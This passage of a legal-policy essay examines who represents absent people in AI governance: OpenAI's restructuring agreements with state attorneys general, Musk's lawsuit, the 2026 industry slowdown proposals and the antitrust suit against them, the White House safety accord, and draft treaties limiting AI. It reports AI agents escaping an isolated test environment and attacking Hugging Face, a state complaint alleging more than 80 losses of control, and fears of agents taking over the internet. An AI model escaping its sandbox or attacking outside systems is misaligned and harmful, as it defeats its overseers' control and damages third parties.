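- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general every quarter.
- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a cut in its own special voting rights. California also gets notice if either headquarters is to leave the state.

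The notice period gives the states time to go to court but not a veto. The foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's mission. The critics had wanted to keep six safeguards from the old structure, with these results:

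| Old safeguard | After the agreements |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit in every decision | Only in decisions about safety and security |
| The charity manages the business | It appoints and removes directors and can halt releases |
| Most directors are independent | Kept, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it | The company must publish the charter that contains this promise |
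| Profits above the caps go to the charity | The caps are gone, and the charity has its stake and warrant |
| The charity governs AGI | Lost, except for the charity's powers over safety and directors |

The power to remove directors is weaker than it looks, because two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board each year. ChatGPT users did worse than the critics. Their main protection is a promise that OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which is worded so loosely that it would be hard to break.

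OpenAI has not published its profit caps in full, so it is difficult to judge whether the public got a good price for giving them up. Suppose that under the old rules the charity received 2 percent of the first $1 trillion of profit and everything after that. (The 2 percent comes from press reports in 2023, and the $1 trillion is invented.) If OpenAI makes $600 billion in profit over its lifetime, the charity gets $12 billion under the old rules and $156 billion from a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI makes $10 trillion, the charity gets about $9 trillion under the old rules but only $2.6 trillion from its stake, plus whatever the warrant adds. Leaving out the warrant, the charity gets the same amount either way if OpenAI makes about $1.3 trillion.

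On these figures, the public did well out of the exchange unless OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the situation the caps existed for. Not For Private Gain noticed that the warrant also rewards the foundation for rapid growth, even though the foundation's safety committee is supposed to slow the company down when necessary. Clearview's class would have had a similar conflict because of its stake in Clearview.

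### An elected official as representative

Unlike Greg Herrick in *Taylor*, Jennings and Bonta knew that they were acting for other people. Neither stood to earn a fee from the deal, as class counsel would have. They could also refuse to agree and sue, a threat the lawyers in *Amchem* could not make, so OpenAI had a reason to offer them better terms.

It is less clear that the interests of the attorneys general matched those of all humanity. The first promise in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble describes the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this promise alongside the protection of charitable assets and the priority of safety. A bigger office in San Francisco is good for Californians but does nothing for a nurse in Nairobi, who is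 equally a beneficiary of the charity. Nothing suggests that Bonta traded safety for jobs, but *Amchem* requires some structural protection against such trades even when the representative is honest.

Elections are only a partial remedy. Only about one in two hundred of the world's people live in California or Delaware, and few of them will vote for an attorney general because of OpenAI's share structure.

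The public had fewer procedural protections than the class members had in any of the class actions. Nobody had to notify the public, although newspapers covered the story for a year. Nobody could opt out, and it is difficult to see how they could have, since the same board governs OpenAI for everyone. Class action law does not require an opt-out when a group seeks an injunction, but a judge must still approve any settlement, and no judge reviewed this agreement. The critics had no hearing at which to question OpenAI's figures, and the attorneys general did not have to answer their letters. Jennings's announcement lists what she obtained but does not explain why 26 percent and a warrant were a fair exchange for the caps.

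On the other hand, the two offices could investigate in ways that judges in class actions seldom do. Jennings had Moelis to analyse the transaction, while the judge in the Clearview case had not checked the company's figures herself. The attorneys general also gave up much less than a class does. California's promise not to object depends on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, and Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none".

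However, only the attorney general and OpenAI can enforce California's memorandum, and they can end it at any time by written agreement. A future attorney general could release OpenAI from its promises without asking the charities or former employees who campaigned for them.

Federal antitrust settlements follow a better procedure. When the Justice Department settles an antitrust lawsuit, it generally has to publish the proposed terms, accept comments for sixty days and respond to them. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. Jennings's review lasted more than a year, so sixty days of comments on a draft would have delayed it only modestly. Outsiders might have spotted weak points, such as the undisclosed warrant terms, while the states could still address them.

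### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, sued in 2024 without waiting for the attorneys general, alleging that the company and its leaders had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he sought hundreds of billions of dollars, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status and the removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, from the board. Twelve former employees also asked the court to hear them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*).

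The states' agreements did not stop Musk's case, and California's memorandum expressly does not affect other litigation. After a three-week trial in May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limits were three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jury and dismissed the claims. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether Microsoft, its largest corporate partner, had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

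Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit and called the result a technicality (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that Musk's appeal might be hard to win (Fortune, 2026).

The case shows that a donor can get to trial, but also that donors are an unreliable substitute for a public official. OpenAI argued that Musk gave his money without conditions. A donor who can't prove that he set conditions may have nothing to enforce, however far the charity has strayed from its purpose. Musk also owned a rival AI company, and OpenAI accused him of trying to hire away its staff. He may well have cared about the charity, but he would have gained from OpenAI's defeat even if the public had not. An ordinary ChatGPT user who had neither donated nor served on the board probably could not have brought the case at all.

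The trial gave the public information that the negotiations had not. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model's release, and had caused other delays by requesting more data. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the objectors in the Clearview appeal, had called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter's testimony is some evidence against his claim, though Kolter gave few details of when or why the committee had intervened.

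Other evidence from the case supports Weissman. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreements. Altman and two other OpenAI leaders held shares in Cerebras.

### The first year under the agreements

OpenAI met the deadline for adding a second independent director to the foundation's board by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. They are legally required to put the mission first when they act for the foundation, but most of the people supervising the company are still reviewing decisions they made as its directors.

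The agreements had faced their hardest test two months earlier, in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI needed a week to realise its own models were responsible. In late June, its engineers had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that the tests did not need to stop.

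The safety committee was later to oversee OpenAI's investigation. But by September, nobody outside the company knew whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs or had its own staff. The coalition judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. It had found no amendments to the company's charter and no sign of a change that would have required advance notice to the states.

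Officials from states that had no part in the agreements over the charity remained free to use other powers to protect their own residents. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general opened an investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection at OpenAI, days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to the company about the Hugging Face attack.

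California went further in November, when Attorney General Bonta sued both the foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and testing dangerous models without proper monitoring. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

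If that is true, a year of access under the memorandum had not made OpenAI open with its supervisor. The regular meetings depend heavily on what the company chooses to disclose, so Bonta had to resort to subpoenas and then a lawsuit. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could have used against OpenAI without the agreement. The suit does at least show that signing the agreement had not made him unwilling to confront the company.

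The complaint asks for civil penalties, which puts Bonta's two roles in conflict. Any penalty the foundation pays would come from the charitable assets he is supposed to protect, while a penalty on the company would fall mostly on its other shareholders.

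## The 2026 AI slowdown and the White House accord

The attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI owed a duty to the public. Between July and November 2026, the leaders of the biggest AI companies discussed how fast AI should improve, which affects even more people than OpenAI's structure does. Nobody in those discussions represented the public until President Trump joined them at the end of September. Any agreement they reached could bind outsiders only in practice.

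### From a letter to an accord

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah. A week later, more than 1,300 people had signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of "automated AI development", in which AI systems help build better ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stressed that the signers wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown, not start one immediately.

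The signers wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

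- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. But the second step raised a legal problem, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei had therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's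 policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Four subscribers sue

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paid subscribers across the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want a court order against the agreement and damages of three times the loss.

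The plaintiffs object to the companies settling among themselves whether to slow down. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They do not claim that the safety worries are fake.

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, covers only joint conduct. Plaintiffs in such cases often look for secret emails, but these four rely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as a sign that he knew he was proposing illegal coordination.

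This is clever, but the statements are vague. As the complaint describes events, nobody announced how much slower the companies would go, for how long, or with which models. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough to suggest an agreement. Executives who read the same essay may each have decided that caution was wise, and Amodei may have mentioned a waiver only because he wanted to stay within the law. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it describes joint work, but it matters what the work was, since sharing safety test results is very different from agreeing on release dates.

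Harm is also hard to show. The plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay, so if the slowdown began with the essay, it had little time to harm them. But they trace the coordination back to the July letter, and a court can issue an injunction to prevent a threatened loss. To win damages, they would still have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement.

Suppose the companies delay by six months an improvement worth $5 a month to each of 20 million subscribers. The subscribers lose $30 each, or $600 million in total. Suppose also that the delay makes a $300 billion cyberattack one percentage point less likely. That is worth $3 billion, mostly to people who don't subscribe. A judge in an antitrust case would ordinarily count the $600 million and ignore the $3 billion, because antitrust law deals with competition in the market for AI services. The subscribers could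 therefore win even if the slowdown was good for absent people as a whole.

Many members of the proposed class may not want the plaintiffs to win. A subscriber who fears AI and welcomes a slowdown would still belong to the class. In *Valley Drug v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a class cannot include people who benefit from the conduct its representatives are challenging. Other courts have been more lenient when every member paid the same overcharge.

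The conflict over money is manageable, because a subscriber who likes the slowdown can opt out or keep the payment. But if a judge forbids the companies to coordinate, she can't opt out of faster AI, and neither can people who have never paid for a chatbot. The four plaintiffs could fairly represent subscribers who want compensation, but the judge should also hear from people who want AI to slow down before deciding whether to forbid coordination.

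### Safety as a reason not to compete

American courts judge most agreements between rivals by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause might count as one of these, because rivals would be promising to stop developing and releasing products.

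A good motive might not protect the agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

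Felstead thinks a judge might treat AI more charitably, because the dangers could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing from the companies. The dangers do differ in scale, but less so in kind, since the people who cross a badly designed bridge did not hire the engineer either.

Companies can also abuse agreements to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. The people who breathed the smog had no part in the alleged agreement. The carmakers were accused of delaying a remedy, whereas the AI companies say they want to delay something dangerous. But a judge who allowed rivals to slow down for good reasons would have to be able to tell those reasons from bad ones.

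The design of a pause affects the legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would work like this:

1. Evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and tells the other developers.
3. They pause work on similar models.
4. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

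If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but so is the chance that everyone will stop. If they all promise one another to pause, the legal risk is much higher. As a compromise, each could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would trigger the pauses. Felstead points out that the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

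A state can shield private agreements from federal antitrust law only if it takes responsibility for them. California required wine producers to set resale prices and punished wholesalers who charged less, but no official checked whether the prices were reasonable. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the state could protect such a scheme only if it had a clear policy of replacing competition and actively supervised what the producers did.

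The Court applied the supervision requirement to a state agency in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Practising dentists held six of the agency's eight seats, and it had told non-dentists, who often charged less, to stop selling teeth whitening. The Court said a supervisor must not compete in the market, must review the substance of decisions, and must be able to veto or change them. These rules protect absent consumers. The wine drinkers had never agreed to pay more, so an official answerable to them had to choose that policy and watch how the sellers used it.

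### What a federal waiver would change

Congress wrote the Sherman Act and can make exceptions to it without meeting the conditions in *Midcal*. Federal officials have much less freedom. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for their scheme to support prices, even if federal officials had known about and approved of it. Trump's signature on an agreement to slow down would not give the AI companies immunity either.

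| Route | Who sets the limits | Can subscribers still sue under antitrust law? |
|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | The companies | Yes |
| Guidance or a promise not to prosecute | The companies, within an agency's guidelines | Yes |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Congress, or the companies if the exemption is broad | Not over anything it covers |
| Law requiring a slowdown | Congress or a regulator | Not over obeying the law |

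Felstead considers the last option the cleanest, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with anyone. The government had already slowed individual companies in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Subscribers had to wait then too, but the companies had not agreed with each other to delay.

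A more modest reform, as Lawfare explained in March, would be for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. This might reassure lawyers who are nervous about joint testing. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may prevent even clearly beneficial cooperation.

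The Defense Production Act offers a model with more supervision. It lets companies make certain agreements for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Federal officials chair the meetings that draft an agreement, and must usually announce them beforehand and let interested people submit their views. Agreements expire after a limited period unless officials renew them. This process would be much better for absent people than the waiver Amodei described, under which the government would not need to take part in the talks.

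At present a slowdown binds subscribers in practice, but they can bring a case like *Buist*. An exemption would take that claim away, so it would bind them in law without individual notice or a chance to opt out. The usual justification is that they elected the people who passed it, which is reasonable if Congress sets the limits itself but weak if Congress only lets the companies set them.

Congress did not seem eager to do either. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing in September that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Altman's position is that companies can start without an exemption. This avoids the political obstacle but leaves the companies exposed to lawsuits if the work turns into an agreement on speed.

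### Four promises at the White House

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps for companies that train and release the most advanced models:

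1. They monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and after release. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the models themselves.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether it works.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

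The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. None of the four steps limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes wording that makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". This avoids most of the antitrust problem, because a company that hires an auditor has not agreed to compete less. But it also means the accord did not carry out the slowdown Amodei had proposed less than three weeks earlier.

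*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. The third step could still be valuable if the auditors are good, because outsiders would not have to rely only on a company's own account of its safeguards. However, companies would choose their own auditors and the reports would go to their own directors, whereas in the banking model that Amodei admires, a public regulator's supervisors work inside the bank.

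### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump described the accord as "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, but a company that abandons the four steps would still break a promise, and breaking a promise usually wrongs the person it was made to.

The person who receives a promise can usually release the other side from it. If the executives made their promises only to Trump and to one another, they and he could agree to drop the outside auditors without asking anyone else, which they could not do if the promises were made to the public. The accord refers to building trust with customers and the public, which supports reading the promises as made to the public, but no customer can enforce them in court.

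The promises might gain some legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission and the states can sue companies that deceive consumers. If a signer tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models, and no auditor does, the broken promise may also count as deception. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI already makes a legal claim of this kind.

Trump also said he was considering a board of about ten people to watch over the industry, and that he would consult the companies before naming someone to oversee the accord. The dental case gives a useful standard for such a board, although it does not apply to the federal government. The board's members should not work for AI companies, and they should be able to examine and overrule safety decisions. A board that only receives the companies' reports would do little to protect absent people.

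The accord could even leave outsiders worse off if it replaces a law that would have protected them better. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of safety failures. Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". But Trump had already rejected calls for regulation, so the realistic alternative that September was probably no accord and no law, and the public gained a little compared with that.

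### Who was missing

Several large developers did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, attended the lunch, but she did not sign. Start-ups did not sign either. The accord requires nothing of them, but customers and insurers may come to expect the same four steps from them, and the signers wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Google can easily pay for an auditor and an independent board committee, but a start-up whose board consists of its two founders and an investor would struggle to form such a committee.

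Critics had already accused Amodei of inviting regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the biggest companies. He replied in August that it depends on the regulation (Fortune, 2026). In a post archived by The Code, he said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and noted that a California law it supported exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. If Congress ever writes the accord into law, a similar exemption would answer much of the start-ups' complaint, but someone would have to ask for it, and companies far above the threshold have little reason to do so.

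The people who use AI, and those whose computers it might attack, had to rely on Trump. He has a better claim to represent Americans than any of the executives, because voters chose him. But he also wants the industry to grow quickly, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with him. The lunch had none of the safeguards against conflicts of interest that *Amchem* requires, though the donation does not show that Trump asked for weaker terms in return.

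House Speaker Mike Johnson was there, but he could not commit Congress, which held no vote on the accord. People in other countries had no representative, and including them would require an agreement between states. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed the week before on a channel for handling AI incidents, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected calls for closer cooperation.

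### Protection without permission

Supporters of a slowdown can argue that nobody needs permission to make other people safer, just as a chemical company doesn't ask the whole town before it mends a leaking tank. Subscribers have no right to a better chatbot by a particular date, and any company may decide on its own to release one later. It can seem odd that four companies should need more permission to delay together.

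But when the companies act together, customers lose the power to leave. A subscriber who dislikes Anthropic's decision to slow down by itself can switch to Gemini, but she may have nowhere to go if all the leading companies slow down. Coffee's view that the threat of exit keeps class lawyers faithful also applies to companies.

Unlike preventing the leak, slowing down AI can harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as Amodei expects, some people will die because of a year's delay, and nobody can know in advance who they are. They have as much at stake as the people a cyberattack would harm.

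Even companies that sincerely want to prevent a disaster may choose the wrong terms. Suppose a slowdown would have these effects:

| Length of slowdown | Change in the companies' profits | Benefit to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| Three months | $10 billion more | $20 billion |
| One year | $5 billion less | $40 billion |

The companies would choose a three-month slowdown. Everyone else would prefer a year, but three months is still better for them than none, so it would be strange to forbid the slowdown for their sake. With different numbers, the companies might slow down for too long, because they could save money on research while subscribers kept paying.

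Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. That goes too far, since Anthropic would also suffer if a rival's model caused a disaster. Karpf is more convincing on enforcement when he points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which the evaluators Amodei invited into Anthropic cannot do.

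The shared danger is a good reason to let companies slow down briefly without everyone's consent, especially if they can speed up again later. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide how long the slowdown lasts, which rivals must join, and who checks compliance. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slowdown would give it more time to deliberate. But that time helps only if someone other than the companies uses it to make decisions.

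### What a poll can replace

Polls are one way to find out what absent people want. In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted from September 17 to 20 and reported by The Straits Times, about 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development.

Judges often cite opt-out rates, which count silence as a yes. Pollsters ask people directly, so the September poll is useful evidence that many Americans share an interest in slower AI. It also makes it harder for the *Buist* plaintiffs to claim to speak for subscribers generally, although people who pay for chatbots may be keener on AI than others.

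However, the poll does not show that 55 percent supported Amodei's plan. Since 73 and 55 add up to 128, at least 28 percent of respondents gave both answers. These people wanted AI to slow down but did not think the companies had done enough, so many of them might prefer a law to an agreement between executives. The poll also does not measure support for the accord, which did not exist yet and would not slow anything down.

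The respondents also did not have to weigh the drawbacks of a slowdown. Someone who likes the idea of slower AI may change her mind if it delays her mother's cancer treatment, or if Chinese companies don't slow down. A pollster could ask her about these possibilities, and a negotiator would learn more from her answers. But she still would not have chosen anyone to negotiate for her, and would have no way to reject a bad agreement. Forty-five percent of respondents did not say that slowing down would be good, and a minority needs someone to argue on its behalf even when the majority is right.

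A poll can replace a negotiator's guesses about what people want, but it cannot replace telling them the actual terms, giving them a loyal representative, or giving them a chance to object.

### Rules with public authors

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that good private procedures cannot make up for the lack of public authorship. Its example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what people may post. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why Meta should have the power to make them. An AI company with excellent auditors would have the same problem.

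Abiri proposes three principles. Institutions that people already accept as authoritative should make the important rules. They should explain the rules in a form that the people affected can recognise and understand. And those people should be able to challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer who can put things right. A president's signature gives the accord some public authority, but less than an act of Congress would. The accord does fairly well on the second principle, since it is only a page long and mostly in plain English, but it gives outsiders no way to challenge anything.

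Abiri defines legitimacy as people's belief that someone holds power rightfully. This is one weakness of his approach, because people sometimes accept unfair arrangements, and they may accept an accord because they have never read it. His principle of contestation reduces this danger by giving the few people who object a way to challenge the accord.

Members of the public can also help draft rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. A similar group could consider a slowdown. Giving it time to hear from doctors and security experts before voting would address the main weakness of a quick poll. But in the 2023 experiment, Anthropic decided what to ask and what to do with the answers, so the participants could only advise it.

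Congress could give the public that power, though companies have done much of the drafting so far. On June 2, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. A Republican and a Democrat in the House had their own draft bill that week. In August, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) called for clear, mandatory rules.

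*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, rejects a pause but proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would answer many of the objections to Amodei's September plan, because a public body could enforce the limits against every company, including his own, and rivals would not need to agree on a pace.

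He heads a company that the law would regulate, and he may be wrong about what is safe or too generous to Anthropic. But members of Congress can change his draft. A start-up founder could ask them for an exemption, a cancer patient could argue that 90 days is too long, and someone whose hospital was hit by a cyberattack could argue that it is too short.

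## Draft treaties to limit AI, non-signing states and later generations

Congress can regulate AI companies in the United States but can't stop one in Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi, so governments would need a treaty to limit AI everywhere. Four days after Amodei's September essay, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, urged international lawyers to start work on regulation. A treaty would have absent parties too, since some states would refuse to sign it and many of the people living with its results would be born after other states signed.

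### Silence between states

Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the basic rule that a treaty creates no "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". A third state is one that has not joined the treaty. It must accept a duty expressly and in writing (Article 35), but the convention presumes that it consents to a right unless it indicates otherwise (Article 36).

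*Shutts* allowed a court to bind gas owners who had said nothing. International law can be stricter about treating silence as consent because there are only about two hundred states, and each has a foreign ministry that can reply when asked.

However, Article 38 leaves room for a treaty rule to bind outsiders once it becomes custom, meaning that states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for this in 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a treaty rule for dividing the seabed had become custom and so bound West Germany, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The court disagreed. It looked for wide participation, including by the states most affected, and for nearly uniform practice. A limit on AI that only the United States and China observed would fail this test.

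*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI and cooperate on its dangers. If so, a state has some duties whether or not it signs a treaty. But a general duty to be careful doesn't oblige it to accept the particular limit other states have chosen.

A treaty can also affect states that never joined it. In 1959, twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which froze all territorial claims, banned military activity and kept the continent open to science. Only those twelve, and later members that do substantial research there, can vote. In the 1980s, Malaysia led a campaign against the treaty at the United Nations, arguing that Antarctica belonged to all humanity. The treaty did not legally bind Malaysia, but its members ran the research stations and had promised to discourage anyone from breaking its principles. Malaysia joined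 in 2011 as a non-voting member.

The founders of the Antarctic regime restricted themselves first, and few outsiders had any activity in Antarctica to give up. Outsiders would have to give up much more under an AI treaty.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is far smarter than humans at every mental task until people know how to do so safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

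The United States and China would join first and would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could admit other powerful states, and the authors want as many countries as possible to join as ordinary members. Everyone who joined would accept three main restrictions:

- **Training.** The draft measures a training run by its total number of calculations, or FLOP. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
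- **Chips.** Any group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.
- **Research.** Members must restrict work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips.

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would not help a cheater much. People could keep using existing models, but a company could not repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

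AI companies would have no seat. Their own governments would bind them through national law, so an American company could at least lobby the Senate, which has to approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. It could not easily escape the limits by moving abroad, because members would normally block AI chip exports to countries outside the agreement.

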